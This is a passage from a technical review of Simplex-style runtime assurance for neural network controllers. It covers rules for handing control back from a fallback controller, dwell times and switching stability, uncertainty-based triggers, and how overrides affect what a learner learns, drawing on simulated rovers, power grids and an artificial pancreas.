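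In the scalar example, suppose the monitor period is one step. Two outward pushes of 0.5 take the machine from 2.71 to 5, the edge of the safe set. The trigger therefore fires when the state is more than 2.71 from zero, and the safer set can be any interval around zero that stays within that distance.

The safety proof needs no information about the learned controller except the range of its commands. When the learned controller regains control, the machine is safe for two periods, and the monitor checks again after one. If the check fails, the fallback controller still has time to act.

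Desai and colleagues add a liveness condition to ensure that control eventually returns to the learned controller. From every state in the safe set, the fallback controller must bring the machine into the safer set within a finite time and keep it there for at least one period, so that the monitor detects it there. The scalar machine fails this condition at exactly 5, where the fallback controller can only hold it in place. At 4.99 the condition holds, but the fallback controller needs thirty steps to bring the machine below 2.71.

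The designer also has to decide how large to make the safer set. If it extends to 2.71, an outward push from 2.70 takes the machine to 3.74, and the fallback controller needs four steps to bring it back. With a set this large, a learned controller that keeps pushing outward acts for only one step at a time. If the set extends only to 1, the learned controller acts for three or four steps at a time, and the monitor switches less often. *SOTER* leaves this choice to the programmer.

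### Return at a distance from the trigger

Phan and colleagues propose two other rules for Neural Simplex, their version of Simplex for neural network controllers. The simpler one returns control when the state is far enough from the trigger boundary. They use it for a simulated rover that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The fallback controller brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and drives on. The trigger fires if the learned controller's command would lead, one step later, to a state where

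clearance < d_safe + v²/(2a) + ε

The clearance is the smallest reading from the rover's 32 distance sensors, and d_safe is the distance that must remain after braking, 0.2 m. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the maximum deceleration, 1.6 m/s². The last term, ε, is 0.01 m and allows for parts of an obstacle that stick out between two sensor beams. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, the braking distance is 0.2 m, so the threshold is 0.41 m. At this speed, a rover driving straight at an obstacle covers 0.08 m per step. Because the monitor tests the predicted state, it takes over when the current clearance falls below 0.49 m.

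Control returns when

clearance ≥ m × v_max × dt + d_safe + v_max²/(2a) + ε

The first term is the distance the rover can cover in m steps of length dt at top speed. With m = 5 and dt = 0.1 s, it is 0.4 m, which brings the return threshold to 0.81 m. After a return, the trigger can't fire at that step or at the next four, so the learned controller acts for at least half a second.

The return threshold is always calculated for top speed, while the trigger threshold falls to 0.21 m when the rover is standing still, so the rule is quite restrictive in tight spaces. The rover is 0.2 m wide, and the learned controller can drive it at full speed down the middle of a passage just over 1 m wide. But if the learned controller loses control there, it can't regain it until the rover reaches a place at least 1.82 m wide. A larger m increases this gap. With m = 20, the return threshold would be 2.01 m,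 which is beyond the sensors' 2 m range, so the learned controller would never regain control.

The general formula in Phan and colleagues' paper mistakenly defines the distance to the trigger boundary as a supremum, the distance to the farthest state where the trigger would fire. It should be an infimum, the distance to the nearest such state. For example, the scalar machine's allowed region runs from −10 to 10, well beyond its safe set. If the trigger fires beyond 3.75 on either side, a machine at 3.7 is only 0.05 from the nearest trigger state but 13.7 from the farthest, at −10. The printed rule would therefore return control almost anywhere. The error doesn't affect the rover's formula, which uses the smallest clearance.

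Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the same idea to groups of robots, each with its own monitor. They measure safety by a margin h and calculate the most that h can fall in one control period. The trigger fires when h is less than this amount, and the learned controller regains control when h is more than m times this amount. They state that the trigger then can't fire for at least m periods. That is true if the largest possible fall per period stays the same, but it can increase if a slow robot speeds up after the learned controller takes over. The rover's rule avoids this by assuming top speed from the start.

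### Return after a simulation, or after retraining

The other Neural Simplex rule simulates the learned controller for T steps from the current state and returns control to it if the trigger would not fire in that time. Phan and colleagues use T = 10 for an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, and report that the exact value of T made little difference.

Phan and colleagues describe SOTER's rule as more conservative because it doesn't depend on what the learned controller would actually do. This is often true, but the rule can be less conservative than simulating the learned controller when that controller is bad. Suppose the scalar machine is at 1, the trigger fires beyond 3.75 and the learned controller always pushes outward. The machine would pass 3.75 on the fourth step, so a ten-step simulation would rule out giving control back. SOTER's rule would allow it, since two steps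 from 1 are safe under any command.

A simulation can still be too short. If the learned controller pushes inward with its full 0.5 from x = 2.6, the machine drifts slowly outward and passes 3.75 on the fourteenth step. A ten-step simulation ends at only about 3.12, so the monitor returns control to the learned controller, which is certain to lose it again.

The larger weakness is that the simulation relies on the model. In the model, the same inward push moves the machine from 2.4 to 2.38 and then closer to zero. If the true growth factor is 1.25, the machine instead moves to 2.5 and reaches 3.91 on the seventh step. A simulation is good evidence after a fallback caused by a poor command, but much weaker evidence after one caused by doubt about the model, unless engineers have since corrected the model.

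Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the fallback controller is in charge. At each step, the software computes the command that the neural network would have given and simulates one step with it. If the trigger would have fired, the command receives a large penalty, and the training algorithm updates the network. In the paper's simulations, the trigger fired less often after retraining. The network must still pass the distance or simulation test before it regains control. The software changes the network only while the fallback controller is in charge, so the version that passes the simulation test is the one that takes over.

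### Chattering, hysteresis and dwell time

If control moved back as soon as the trigger stopped firing, a learned controller that steers towards the boundary would lose and regain control every few steps, which is called chattering. One remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for the two switches, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The rover's thresholds of 0.41 m and 0.81 m are an example. The other common remedy is a dwell time.

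A dwell time based on the worst case can remove most of the benefit of the learned controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), a delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its path. Jäger and colleagues simulated their fallback controller about 1.2 million times and found that it needed at most 12.45 seconds to bring the robot back to the path, so they made this the dwell time. On a simulated square track, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. The combined system stayed within the limit but averaged only 0.492 m/s, barely faster than the fallback controller's 0.490 m/s. Jäger and colleagues attribute the lost speed to both the long dwell time and a cautious trigger.

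Their next design replaces the fixed time with a test of the state. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, return control when a Lyapunov function V of the fallback controller satisfies

V(x) ≤ αc

where c marks the edge of a region in which the fallback controller provably settles, and the hysteresis ratio α is at most 1. The fallback controller then stays in charge for as long as the situation requires. In experiments on a real robot with one of the fallback controllers and the most cautious trigger, interventions lasted 2.0 seconds on average on a gentle curve and 12.7 seconds on a tight one, though there were only six and four of them. The ratio itself had no systematic effect in simulation, where Jäger and colleagues tried values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.

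*ELEVATE* (2026) combines a test of the robot's state with a short wait. Its four-legged robot uses several controllers to reach high objects by leaning against a wall. After the robot climbs down, the ordinary walking controller may take over only when the body tilts by at most 0.20 radians, every joint moves at less than 1.0 radian per second, and both conditions have held for 0.3 seconds. The wait prevents a single sensor reading that happens to meet the limits from triggering the return. The rule checks whether the robot has settled, without testing the controller that is about to take over.

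A designer can also choose the length of the recovery in advance. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) inserts a recovery mode for a fixed time and optimises when it starts. It scores each intervention by comparing the state after the recovery with the state the machine would have reached without it, so an intervention that brings no improvement scores zero.

### How switching can destabilise a machine

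Like a mixture of two controllers, rapid switching can make a machine unstable even when both controllers are stable. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) refers to a long line of such examples with two state variables. One can be built from two spirals. In mode A, the state changes at the rates

x₁: −0.25x₁ + πx₂
x₂: −0.25x₂ − (π/4)x₁

and in mode B at the rates

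x₁: −0.25x₁ + (π/4)x₂
x₂: −0.25x₂ − πx₁

In both modes the state spirals inward along ellipses, making a quarter turn each second. A's ellipses are twice as long in the x₁ direction as in the x₂ direction, and B's are twice as long in the x₂ direction as in the x₁ direction. From x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a quarter turn in mode A carries the state out to the long end of A's ellipse. If the machine then switches to B, the state is at the short end of B's ellipse, and the next quarter turn carries it outward again.

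| Time in seconds | Distance from target, A throughout | Switching every second | Switching every 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 2.43 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 3.78 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 14.3 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 204 | 0.80 |

The dwell-time bound tells the designer how slow the switching must be. Each mode has its own Lyapunov function, x₁² + 4x₂² for A and 4x₁² + x₂² for B, and each function decays at a rate of 0.5 per second while its mode is active. At a switch, the relevant function changes, and its value can jump by a factor of up to μ = 4. The decay between switches has to outweigh this jump, which it does if the average time between switches is longer than

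ln(μ) / decay rate = ln(4) / 0.5 ≈ 2.8 seconds

This agrees with the table, where switching every second makes the state grow and switching every three seconds lets it shrink slowly.

Hespanha and Morse prove in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that switching only needs to be slow on average for stability, so a few quick switches are acceptable if longer intervals make up for them. This may not be enough for a machine with constraints. Three quick switches in the example can multiply the Lyapunov function by 64 before it decays again, and the machine might leave the allowed region in the meantime.

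The bound also assumes that both modes are stable, which nobody has shown for the learned controller. Suppose that its Lyapunov function can grow at a rate of up to g while it acts. For the function to shrink over a full cycle of two switches, the fallback controller must stay in charge for longer than

(2 ln(μ) + g × time under the learned controller) / decay rate

With μ = 4, g = 0.5 and two seconds under the learned controller, the required dwell time is about 7.5 seconds. It increases with the length of the learned controller's turn, so no fixed dwell time is enough if those turns can be arbitrarily long. The designer would also need to know g, which is difficult to determine when the learned controller is a neural network.

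Jäger and colleagues' 2026 rule has a similar gap. They argue that dwell times are unnecessary because one Lyapunov function covers all the switching once the state is inside the certified region. But they verify that function only for the fallback controllers. The argument would apply to the learned controller only if that controller also made the function decrease.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) covers the case where the designer doesn't know the dynamics needed to calculate a dwell time. The algorithm estimates each mode's dynamics from data and uses the estimates to choose both the controller and the minimum dwell time. At each switch, the expected squared size of the state must be at most a fixed fraction of its value at the previous switch, plus an allowance for noise. Chekan and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret, meaning how much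 worse it performs than an algorithm that knows the dynamics, grows roughly as the number of switches to the power 3/4. Sixteen times as many switches therefore lead to about eight times as much regret, apart from a separate term for switches that add to the regret of later ones. But the algorithm designs a stabilising controller for each mode of a linear system, so this result doesn't cover an arbitrary learned controller either.

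### Does the return rule affect safety?

Phan and colleagues emphasise that the choice of return rule does not affect safety. This is nearly right when safety means satisfying constraints, because if the trigger always fires in time, the fallback controller can recover the machine no matter how often control has switched between the two controllers.

In Neural Simplex, the monitor tests a command against the trigger only if the learned controller was already in charge at the previous step, so the first command after a return goes to the machine without that test. Phan and colleagues therefore require that the trigger can't fire in any state where the return condition holds. Their two intended rules meet this requirement, but the misprinted distance rule doesn't. It could return control when the scalar machine is at 4.9. An outward push of 0.5 would then move the machine to 6.38, and the fallback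 controller can't recover it from there. Jäger and colleagues' 2026 algorithm also skips the test for the first command, and relies on the state being well inside the certified region.

The claim also depends heavily on the trigger being sound, because if it sometimes fires too late, every return of control creates another opportunity for failure. Jäger and colleagues injected faults into the main controller on their real robot and varied how far ahead the trigger looked. With a single fallback controller and a look-ahead of 0.25 seconds, they counted 42 interventions and 27 violations of the 1 m limit. With 0.75 seconds, they counted 46 interventions and no violations. The monitor with the 0.25-second look-ahead would have been safer if it had never returned control after the first intervention.

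Even a perfect trigger doesn't guarantee stability. In the SOTER example with a safer set of 1, a learned controller that always pushes outward drives the machine past 2.71, the fallback controller brings it back below 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The machine never breaks a constraint, but it never settles at its target either. Longer simulations or larger gaps between the thresholds slow the cycle but don't guarantee that it ends. Limiting the total number of returns to the learned controller does guarantee this, provided the fallback controller can still bring the machine to its target after the last return. CALF-Wrapper, for example, gets its stability this way.

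### Why the fallback period provides so little evidence

A return rule based on confidence needs data, but during a fallback all the data come from the fallback controller. They may say almost nothing about what would happen under the learned controller. Suppose that the scalar machine follows

next state = ax + bu

and that the fallback controller applies u = −0.7x. The state halves at each step, which fits the original model with a = 1.2 and b = 1. But it fits a = 1.55 and b = 1.5 equally well, because 1.55 − 0.7 × 1.5 is also 0.5. Now suppose the learned controller would apply u = −0.3x. In the first case the state shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, and in the second it grows by a factor of 1.10. The monitor can't tell these cases apart however long it watches the fallback controller, since the fallback controller always combines the same state with the same input.

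If the learned controller failed in a region that the fallback controller avoids, the system collects no new measurements there, so confidence in the model for that region may never recover. The 2014 rule of Akametalu and colleagues keeps the system out of such a region until a new model is ready, but without new data from the region, the new model will be just as uncertain there.

Confidence in the model can also recover without the model improving. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.25, the model uses 1.2, and a monitor triggers the fallback controller when the prediction error exceeds 0.1. The error is 0.05x, so the monitor triggers when x passes 2. As the fallback controller brings the machine towards zero, the error shrinks to 0.05 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 0.2. A rule based only on the size of the error would then return control, even though the model still uses 1.2. The local confidence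 rule of 2017 can fail in a similar way when the machine moves to a region with better data.

Monitoring the growth factor itself would be better, because it doesn't appear to improve when the machine moves. But the factor is harder to measure when x is small. With sensor noise of 0.01, a single measurement at x = 2 determines the factor to within 0.005, while one at x = 0.2 determines it only to within 0.05, which is as large as the change the monitor has to detect. A fallback controller that keeps x small therefore also removes the information needed to decide whether to give control back.

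### Shadow mode, graded authority and fresh tests

In shadow mode, the learned controller receives the real sensor readings and computes commands, but the machine doesn't carry them out. Neural Simplex uses this to collect its training examples. Shadow mode adds little risk and can reveal a crashed program, erratic output or commands that would trigger an immediate fallback. In the example with two possible machines, though, it would show only that the learned controller still computes −0.3x. Engineers would have to simulate the effects of that command, and the available data don't show which of the two machines to simulate. Shadow mode also tests the learned controller only in states that the fallback controller visits, so it doesn't show how the learned controller would handle the results of its own mistakes. It is therefore convincing evidence for giving back control when the fault was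 in the learned controller and engineers trust their model of the machine, but it can't resolve doubts about the machine itself.

Graded authority lets the learned controller influence the machine a little at first and more later. One way to do this is to use a weighted average of the two controllers' commands, but Li and colleagues proved that this can be unstable even when both controllers are stable. In their 2026 review of these designs, Jäger and colleagues add that the two commands may cancel each other out or hold the machine at an unintended resting point.

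Limiting the difference between the learned and fallback commands is more promising for linear machines. The argument behind Lu and Mo's second trigger implies that a scalar machine with unlimited input and a fallback gain of −0.7 stays within 2M of its target if the applied command never differs from the fallback command by more than M. A designer could start with M = 0.25 and double it after each successful stage, so that the machine stays within 0.5, then 1, then 2. Each stage produces real data about commands that the fallback controller wouldn't have given. This approach is weaker for nonlinear machines, which may behave well close to their target and badly further out.

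While the fallback controller is in charge, the software can collect the missing data by adding a small known input to the controller's command. An extra push of 0.1 moves the next state by 0.10 if b is 1 and by 0.15 if b is 1.5, so one test distinguishes the two machines if the sensor noise is well below 0.05. The test disturbs the machine slightly, so the monitor should allow it only when the state is far enough inside the safe set to stay there despite the disturbance.

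The learned controller can then take over for short trials. SOTER's rule identifies states from which a brief trial is safe whatever the controller does, though it gives no reason to expect the trial to succeed. If thirty independent trials all succeed, a designer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 10 per cent. That is weak evidence of reliability for a machine that runs all day, and it applies only to the states tested. If the original failure happened at x = 4, successful trials around x = 1 justify returning control only with a tighter trigger, which the designer can relax as trials further out succeed.

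## Simulation studies of triggers and of learning under a fallback

The triggers in the proofs compare the machine's state, or the error of its model, with a limit that engineers work out in advance. When they can't work out a limit, designers often let the learned controller act until its neural network shows signs of uncertainty. Researchers have tested this approach mostly in simulation. Simulations have also shown that a fallback controller changes what the learned controller learns, and can leave it worse at staying safe on its own.

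### Three measures of uncertainty

A neural network produces an output even when the input is unlike anything in its training data, and the output alone doesn't show whether the input was familiar. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three measures that might identify unfamiliar inputs. The example was video streaming, where a program chooses the picture quality of each few seconds of video. The learned controller was Pensieve, a neural network that chooses well on connections like those it was trained on. The fallback controller was a simple, widely tested rule.

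Novelty detection uses only the network's input. A separate program learns which region contains most of the training inputs and raises an alarm when an input falls outside it. In this study, the inputs were the average and the spread of recent download speeds, and the fallback rule took over after three alarms in a row.

The other two measures use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. Training pushes the networks towards similar outputs on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement suggests that the input is new. An agent ensemble has five complete controllers and measures how much their choices differ. A value ensemble has one controller and five critics, and measures how much the critics' estimates of future reward differ.

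For a fair comparison, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three triggers reduced performance on familiar connections by the same amount. They then trained the learned controller on one of six data sets and tested it on another, giving 30 mismatched pairs. Without a trigger, the learned controller usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing at random. All three triggers improved the learned controller's mean, median and worst scores.

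| Measure | Training time | Result over the 30 mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | under 8 seconds | best mean score and best worst case |
| Value ensemble | about 4 hours per critic | highest single score |
| Agent ensemble | about 8 hours per controller | mean score below random choice, despite a slightly better median |

Rotman and colleagues suggest that the agent ensemble did so badly because each controller can learn a different good policy, so the five disagree even on familiar connections. Calibration on familiar data would then set the threshold high enough to tolerate this disagreement, and the trigger would miss real problems. The critics would avoid this because they all estimate the value of the same controller. The form of the trigger may also have contributed, since it responds to how much the disagreement varied over the last five steps and wouldn't detect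 high but steady disagreement.

### Doubt and chance in a power network

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) applies a more refined value ensemble to a simulated local power grid. Every hour, the learned controller sets generator output, battery charging and switch positions to keep costs low and voltages and line loads within limits. The main test network has 907 connection points, and each action consists of 286 numbers.

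Each critic predicts a whole distribution of future rewards instead of a single figure. This lets Zhang separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, such as passing clouds over solar panels, which more training data can't remove. The other is lack of knowledge, which appears as disagreement between the critics' distributions. If q_b(τ) is the reward that critic b places at quantile τ, and q̄(τ) is the average over all critics, then

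disagreement = average over critics of ∫ (q_b(τ) − q̄(τ))² dτ

Suppose one critic predicts a reward of 8 or 12 with equal probability, and another predicts 10 or 14. The average forecast is 9 or 13, and each critic differs from it by 1 at every quantile. The disagreement, measured as the mean squared difference, is therefore 1, while the variance within each forecast is 4. If one critic is instead certain of 8 and the other certain of 12, the disagreement is 4 and the variance within each forecast is zero. Only the disagreement triggers the fallback, because an ordinary cloudy day can be hard to predict even when the controller is reliable.

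The fallback controller uses optimisation to look for the cheapest action for the current hour that satisfies every constraint in a simplified model of the grid. Because it considers only that hour, it does not plan ahead to save battery charge for an expensive evening, whereas a good learned controller can. The learned controller regains control as soon as the disagreement falls below the trigger threshold. The rule has no dwell time and no separate return threshold, so control could switch rapidly back and forth if the disagreement hovers near the trigger threshold.

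### Setting the threshold on harmful cases

Rotman and colleagues chose their thresholds by how much the triggers reduced performance on familiar data. Zhang instead uses held-out critical states, where the learned controller's later rewards or constraint violations are worse than a reference policy's by more than a set tolerance. The designer chooses what share of these states the trigger may miss, and the threshold is the corresponding low quantile of their disagreement scores.

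With 200 critical states and a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, the threshold lies near the tenth-lowest score, so the trigger catches about 190 of the 200. The miss rate on new critical states could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent, even if the states are independent and the new ones are of the same kind. States from the same simulated day resemble one another, so taking the 200 states from only ten days would make that range wider. Zhang draws the critical states from artificial disruptions such as surges in demand and sudden losses of solar power. The miss rate could be quite different for other kinds of disruption.

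The scores of separately trained ensembles aren't comparable either, so Zhang calibrates each model individually. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold again when they retrain the learned controller, whereas in a standard Simplex design they could leave the monitor unchanged.

In the closed-loop test, with a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, the fallback controller took over in 75.8 per cent of the held-out episodes. This removed 94.0 per cent of the gap in constraint violations between the learned controller and the reference policy in critical states, and 90.7 per cent of the gap in reward. With a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, it took over in 61.5 per cent of episodes and removed 88.0 per cent of the gap in violations. Taking over at random in the same shares of episodes would be expected to remove at most about 76 and 62 per cent of the gap, respectively. The disagreement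 score therefore picks out the harmful cases, though the fallback controller still had to take over in most episodes.

In Zhang's comparison, ensembles and novelty detectors were about equally good at telling unusual episodes from ordinary ones. When they caught 95 per cent of the unusual episodes, the best ensemble raised false alarms in 5.8 per cent of ordinary ones, and the best novelty detector in 5.9 per cent. They differed in how well their scores ranked episodes by the fall in the learned controller's performance. The ensemble's score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward and 0.46 with the increase in violations, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For the novelty detectors, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.11. Novelty detectors are an easy way to find out that conditions have changed, but in this study they gave almost no indication of whether the change did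 any harm.

### Why most alarms can be false

Detection rates like these can mislead when critical states are rare, because most alarms may be false. Suppose one state in 1,000 is critical, and the trigger catches 95 per cent of critical states and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 states, 100 are critical and the trigger catches 95 of them. It also gives 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 states, so only about 2 per cent of its 5,090 alarms are genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

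For a controller that decides once an hour, a 5 per cent false alarm rate would mean at least one false alarm on 71 per cent of normal days if the errors were independent. The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback controller. In a power grid, electricity may be slightly more expensive for an hour. The harm is much greater if the machine has to stop, or if operators start to ignore the alarms.

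Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If errors at successive steps were independent, requiring three alarms would cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.0125 per cent and the detection rate from 95 to 86 per cent. About 87 per cent of alarms would then be genuine. In practice, successive inputs are similar, so false alarms come in runs and the improvement is smaller. Waiting also uses up time that the fallback controller may need. A two-step delay is too long for the scalar machine with a one-step trigger at 3.75, because two more outward pushes can take it beyond recovery.

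The 75.8 per cent fallback rate in Zhang's study comes from unusual episodes chosen to test the trigger. An operator can't infer from it how often the fallback controller would act in an ordinary year, or what share of those interventions would be necessary.

All three measures can also miss a change in the machine, because they respond to the network's inputs and a machine can change without producing unusual ones. If damage raises the scalar machine's growth factor while the machine is at a state it has visited many times, networks that receive only x give the same outputs as before, and their disagreement stays the same. The uncertainty monitor in *RSimplex* would detect the damage. Zhang lists ageing cables and worn insulation among the conditions that can mislead a learned controller, but the test scenarios alter only demand, solar output, prices and sensor readings, not the grid itself.

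Zhang also tests false sensor data planted by an attacker. The disagreement generally rises as the attack gets stronger, which is encouraging. But the simulated attacker tries only to lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted violations, while a real attacker who knew about the trigger would also have good reason to keep the disagreement low. Even a trigger that fires in time helps little if the fallback controller uses the same false data.

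### A trigger that can afford to be wrong

CALF-Wrapper lets the learned controller act when its critic's estimate reaches a new record, and it doesn't measure uncertainty. Malaniya and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments. The tasks were to balance a pendulum upright, use a cart to swing up a pole and hold it there, steer an underwater vehicle to an opening while avoiding a contaminated zone, and guide a robot to its goal, with extra reward for catching a moving treasure on the way.

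The simulations tested the wrapper with learned controllers saved at different stages of training and given different numbers of random turns. Under the recommended setting, called Guarded, random turns are planned for about a tenth of the steps, mostly early in the run. The table gives each case's average reward over 100 runs, all of which ended in the goal set.

| Environment | Fallback controller alone | Guarded, well-trained controller | Guarded, poorly trained controller |
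|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −203 | −376 |
| Cart and pole | −763 | −481 | −614 |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −498 | −1,889 |
| Treasure robot | −30 | 33 | −116 |

The well-trained controllers reached the goal on their own in 77 per cent of pendulum runs, 92 per cent of cart runs and all of the underwater runs. The wrapper therefore made the pendulum and the cart more reliable, and it outperformed the fallback controller in all four environments. With a poorly trained controller, the wrapper still reached the goal but could perform far worse than the fallback controller alone. In the underwater environment, its loss was almost three times as large. Guaranteeing that the system reaches the goal does not prevent a large loss of performance, so designers should compare the combined system with the fallback controller before deploying it.

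Average reward alone can also hide failures to reach the goal. In the treasure environment, a setting with more random turns earned an average of 34.3 and reached the goal in 98 per cent of runs. The next setting up earned 34.0 and reached it in 6 per cent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem sets no deadline and each simulated run ends after a fixed number of steps. Even the perfect scores, 100 successes in 100 runs, are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

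The threshold for a new record mattered little unless it was set very high. Malaniya and colleagues suggest setting it to the range of rewards inside the goal set, and they tested values from one sixteenth to 1,024 times that. Every run reached the goal, but rewards dropped sharply once the threshold reached about 16 times the suggested value in the underwater and treasure environments, and about 256 times in the pendulum environment.

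They also added random noise to the critic's estimates. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 times the threshold had little effect. At 200 times, the average reward fell from −560 to −658 for the underwater vehicle and from 23 to −22 for the treasure robot, but every run still reached the goal. Those rewards are close to what the fallback controller earns alone. This is expected, because a large random error soon sets a record that later estimates rarely beat, and the learned controller then hardly acts. The wrapper can tolerate a bad critic because its fallback controller works from every starting state. An uncertainty trigger for a machine with a limited safe set must be reliable, since a late alarm can mean a crash.

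Training the controller itself to reach the goal is a serious alternative to a fallback. Malaniya and colleagues trained controllers with a penalty for failure that the algorithm adjusts automatically. When fully trained, these controllers reached the goal without a fallback in 100, 100, 100 and 99 per cent of runs in the four environments, though they received less reward than the Guarded wrapper. Early in training, their success rates were 0, 97, 1 and 79 per cent. The wrapper's advantage is therefore greatest when the learned controller is only partly trained, which is also when it receives the least reward.

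### What the learner learns from an override

A learner that explores by trial and error will try dangerous commands, so engineers may want the fallback controller to be active during training too. The training algorithm then needs a rule for what to record each time the monitor overrides a command. In the Neural Simplex study, Phan and colleagues compared two such rules on a simulated inverted pendulum.

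In one version, the fallback controller replaced the learner's unrecoverable command with its own, the algorithm recorded the replacement as its training example, and the run continued. In the other, the algorithm recorded the learner's command with a large penalty, and the fallback controller ended the run safely. Phan and colleagues trained for a million steps with each of two standard algorithms. They then tested the learned controllers alone from 1,000 starting states, stopping any run at its first unrecoverable command.

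The controllers trained on replaced commands produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The controllers trained with penalties produced none and completed all 500 steps every time. Replacing the bad commands with random safe ones instead of the fallback controller's also led to failure in every run.

In the scalar machine at x = 3.9, the learner proposes an outward push of 0.5, and the monitor applies −1 instead. The training data then record that −1 leads from 3.9 to 3.68, but not that the proposed push would have led to 5.18, outside the safe set. The learner is therefore not trained to stop proposing it. This does no harm during training, because the monitor overrides the push every time, but the learner comes to depend on the monitor.

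This result is a strong warning against silent overrides, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The two versions differ in the recorded command, the penalty and whether the run continues. A learner that received a penalty for each override and then continued might have done as well. Phan and colleagues also report only one training run for each combination of algorithm and method, and reinforcement learning results can vary considerably with the random starting values.

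In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton and colleagues set a higher standard for such comparisons. An ablation study removes one component at a time to find out what each contributes. They trained 880 agents, using ten random starting values for each of 88 combinations, and averaged the results. They also distinguish between using runtime assurance (a monitor that overrides unsafe commands) during training and using it afterward, because an agent can look safe with the monitor on and fail as soon as it is off, and the pendulum controllers trained on replaced commands are an extreme case of this.

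*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a benefit from combining an override with a penalty. Its agents choose both a command and how long to hold it, so a longer average hold time means less communication. Removing both the override and the penalty shortened the average hold time from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a cart and pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. It also roughly doubled one measure of deviation from the target for the cart and pole and tripled it for the quadrotor.

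These figures are consistent with those of Phan and colleagues if the penalty teaches the learner, but they don't prove that it does, because the experiment removed both components at once. The override also remains available after training, so the better results combine what the agent learned with the help it still receives. In another pendulum test in the same paper, the holding time was fixed and the agents could choose only the command. The override then acted on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the system behaved much like the conventional linear controller behind the override. If an evaluation had reported only the combined system's performance, readers could have credited the learned controller with work that the override was doing.

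How often a learned controller needs the fallback matters even if the fallback works well. If the fallback fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, a controller that needs it in 10 per cent of runs would have one failure per 100,000 runs, while one that needs it in 0.8 per cent of runs would have one per 1.25 million.

### Retraining while the fallback controller acts

Neural Simplex achieved a reduction of that size by retraining the learned controller whenever the fallback controller was active. Phan and colleagues ran their simulated rover from 10,000 random starting positions among 12 fixed obstacles. The trigger fired in 456 runs, and the fallback controller acted for 70,974 steps, an average of about 16 seconds per affected run. Each of these steps updated the network once. They then tested the network alone, at several stages of retraining, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

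| Updates | Runs that met the trigger condition | Runs out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Safety and performance both improved eventually, but not at every stage. After 20,000 updates, the learned controller was more cautious, but its average reward was slightly lower than before retraining and more runs ended without reaching the target in time. A return rule that gave back control after a fixed number of updates could therefore have done so too early, which is a reason to test the updated network first.

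Phan and colleagues report that continuing the original training was much less efficient, and that even 3 million additional samples helped less than the 71,000 updates. They attribute this to retraining during operation focusing on states that the machine actually visits. Keeping the old training data also improved their results by making learning more stable. Adding noise to the recorded commands and collecting examples while the learned controller was in charge helped by giving the network more varied examples.

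The rover met the same 12 obstacles in training, retraining and testing, so the improvement shows that the network learned to handle this obstacle field but is weaker evidence that it could handle a new one. The rover still needs its monitor because eight trigger events remained.

The insulin study used a simulated artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and sets how much insulin to deliver. The controller should keep blood sugar between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. Too much insulin is the greater danger because the device can't remove insulin it has delivered. The fallback controller can only switch off the pump, so the monitor has to trigger it before the insulin already delivered is enough to push blood sugar below 4.

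Phan and colleagues stopped the initial training early to get a poor controller. The trigger fired in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original controller produced an unrecoverable command every time, and the retrained one never did. The average reward rose from 824 to 2,402. The paper reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with the 250 runs in which the fallback controller acted, since each step under that controller should produce an update.

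The safety condition in this study covers only low blood sugar. Switching off the pump can't lower high blood sugar, so the upper limit appears only in the reward. A fallback that prevents one kind of harm can allow another to continue, and here high blood sugar becomes a greater concern the longer the pump stays off.

### When the monitor and the simulator share a model

The monitor in Neural Simplex predicts the result of each command by simulating the machine. In these tests the machine was itself a simulation built on the same model, so the predictions were correct apart from details such as obstacles between the rover's sensor beams. The tests check the switching logic, the code and the learning algorithm, but they can't show what happens when the model is wrong.

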